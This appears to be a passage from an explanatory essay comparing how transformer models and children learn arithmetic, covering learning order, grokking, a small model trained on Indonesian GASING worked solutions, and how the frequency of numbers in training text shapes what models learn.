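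The two studies probably disagree about the units digit because they set different problems. The answer's units digit depends on one of 100 possible pairs of digits when there are two numbers, but on one of 10,000 combinations when there are four. The order of learning also differs in other tasks. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a small transformer that added two numbers of up to four digits learned the leading digit of the answer, which can only be 0 or 1, while its overall progress had stalled. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a transformer that multiplied four-digit numbers learned the outermost digits of the product first and the middle ones last. Each outermost digit depends directly on one pair of digits, while the middle ones depend on as many as four pairs. All these models learned easier parts first, but which parts were easier depended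 on the problem.

Human methods help models for a similar reason. Qiu and colleagues' one-layer model solved none of the multiplications of two five-digit numbers. It solved 80% when it wrote out its working, and almost all when it also wrote the answer in reverse, starting with the units. For division, however, reversing the answer cut a deeper model's accuracy from 65% to 30%, because long division starts with the highest digit. Written steps help when the information required for each step is available. This is true for both people and transformers, so it is better evidence about arithmetic than about shared cognitive processes.

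### Grokking as a contrast

Some small networks seem to change their method suddenly. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained networks on small sets of arithmetic problems and continued long after the networks had memorised the examples. The networks then abruptly began to solve problems outside the training set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this change, called grokking, as a shift from memorisation to understanding. It looks more like one method replacing another than like overlapping waves, in which several methods coexist and gradually become more or less common.

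Later research suggests that grokking is less sudden and less certain than it first appeared. According to *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), one explanation is that a structured mechanism grows gradually in the network's weights. A general solution could then develop alongside the memorised one long before it shows in the answers. Longer training doesn't always help, either. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a small transformer trained for 1.5 million steps got about 98% of familiar sums and subtractions right, but none of 40 held-out combinations of 5 and 7. This was a single run, so it shows only that grokking can fail to happen.

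Pretraining also differs from these experiments because a large model is trained on most of its text only about once, so it has less chance to memorise a small set of examples. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* reports that grokking still occurs, but at different times for different groups of data. If arithmetic heuristics form this way, each could appear abruptly while the total rises smoothly, as with the ten imaginary neurons. Researchers could check this by tracking individual neurons through closely spaced checkpoints, including some before step 23,000.

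A quick improvement counts as grokking only if the model had already memorised its training problems. Qiu and colleagues use the word for two rapid drops in their model's errors on division, but they trained it on randomly generated problems and do not report that it memorised them first.

### A small model taught from lesson texts

Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, report a development that sounds more like a child's. They trained a small model, with 86 million parameters, on 90,000 arithmetic problems with worked solutions in Indonesian. The solutions follow GASING, an Indonesian teaching method that works from left to right and corrects earlier digits when there is a carry. For 349 + 182, it goes like this:

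1. Add the hundreds: 3 + 1 = 4. The answer so far is 4.
2. Add the tens: 4 + 8 = 12. Raise the 4 to 5 and write 2, which gives 52.
3. Add the units: 9 + 2 = 11. Raise the 2 to 3 and write 1, which gives 531.

The model's accuracy on new problems stayed below 10% at first, then climbed quickly to about 60%, and finally rose more slowly to over 80%. Addition and subtraction improved first, followed by multiplication and then division.

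The model had learned the outline of the procedure before its accuracy rose. When the researchers blocked its access to an earlier step that a later step needed, its predictions got worse by more than when they blocked an unrelated step. But it got many of the small sums inside the procedure wrong. If it wrote 4 + 8 = 13 in the second step above, it could do everything else correctly and still end with 541. The model made fewer of these errors during the middle phase. A simple classifier could also predict the result of a small sum more accurately from the model's internal vectors just before the model wrote it.

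Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this to *mencongak*, the Indonesian word for mental arithmetic. In their view, the model first learned a procedure and then began to retrieve small results without working them out. But a child who moves from counting to recall used to count out sums like 4 + 8, and this model never did. The lesson texts gave 12 as the result of a single step, so the model had to produce it directly from the beginning and became better at it with training. Its written procedure stayed the same throughout. The closest human comparison is a child who has learned to decompose a sum but doesn't yet know the smaller sums well.

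The classifier also does not show how the model produced 12. It may have memorised 4 + 8, or several heuristics may have combined to favour the right digits.

### Where the practice comes from

In Siegler and Shrager's account, counting gives children the practice that eventually lets them answer without counting. Finger-counting fades through the same process in Rahman and Shrager's Small Math Model.

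During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. If the text contains "3 + 4 = 7" and the model gives 6 the highest probability, training raises the probability of 7 and lowers that of 6. In the 1984 account, a child who miscounts strengthens her own mistake. Pretraining doesn't reinforce a model's own errors in this way, though the model can learn mistakes that appear in the text.

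Children and models also practise different problems. Children use counting most for sums they can't yet recall, while models get the most practice with whatever is common in their training text. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, compared accuracy on multiplications involving frequent numbers with accuracy on those involving rare ones, and the gap widened during training. This doesn't prove that frequency caused the gap, because common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Any gap would also be small while a model still gets nearly every problem wrong.

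Experiments that change the training text give better evidence. When Chan and colleagues made all countries about equally common in the training data, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned to compare areas sooner. Fu and colleagues altered the numbers in ordinary text before training small transformers on it. In one version, they replaced the numbers in one passage with those from another, so the numbers no longer fitted the words around them. A simple classifier was then much worse at reading properties such as a number's last digit from the model's representations. When they instead drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, the classifier did no better than chance. Models therefore learn about numbers partly from the surrounding words and numbers, not only from written sums.

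After pretraining, developers can train a model on its own answers, as Chen and colleagues did when they trained QwQ on its shortened replies. A closer match to how children learn from their own counting would be to have a model work out sums in writing and then train it to give those answers immediately. Unless someone removed the wrong answers first, the model would also learn its own mistakes, as a child who counts carelessly does.
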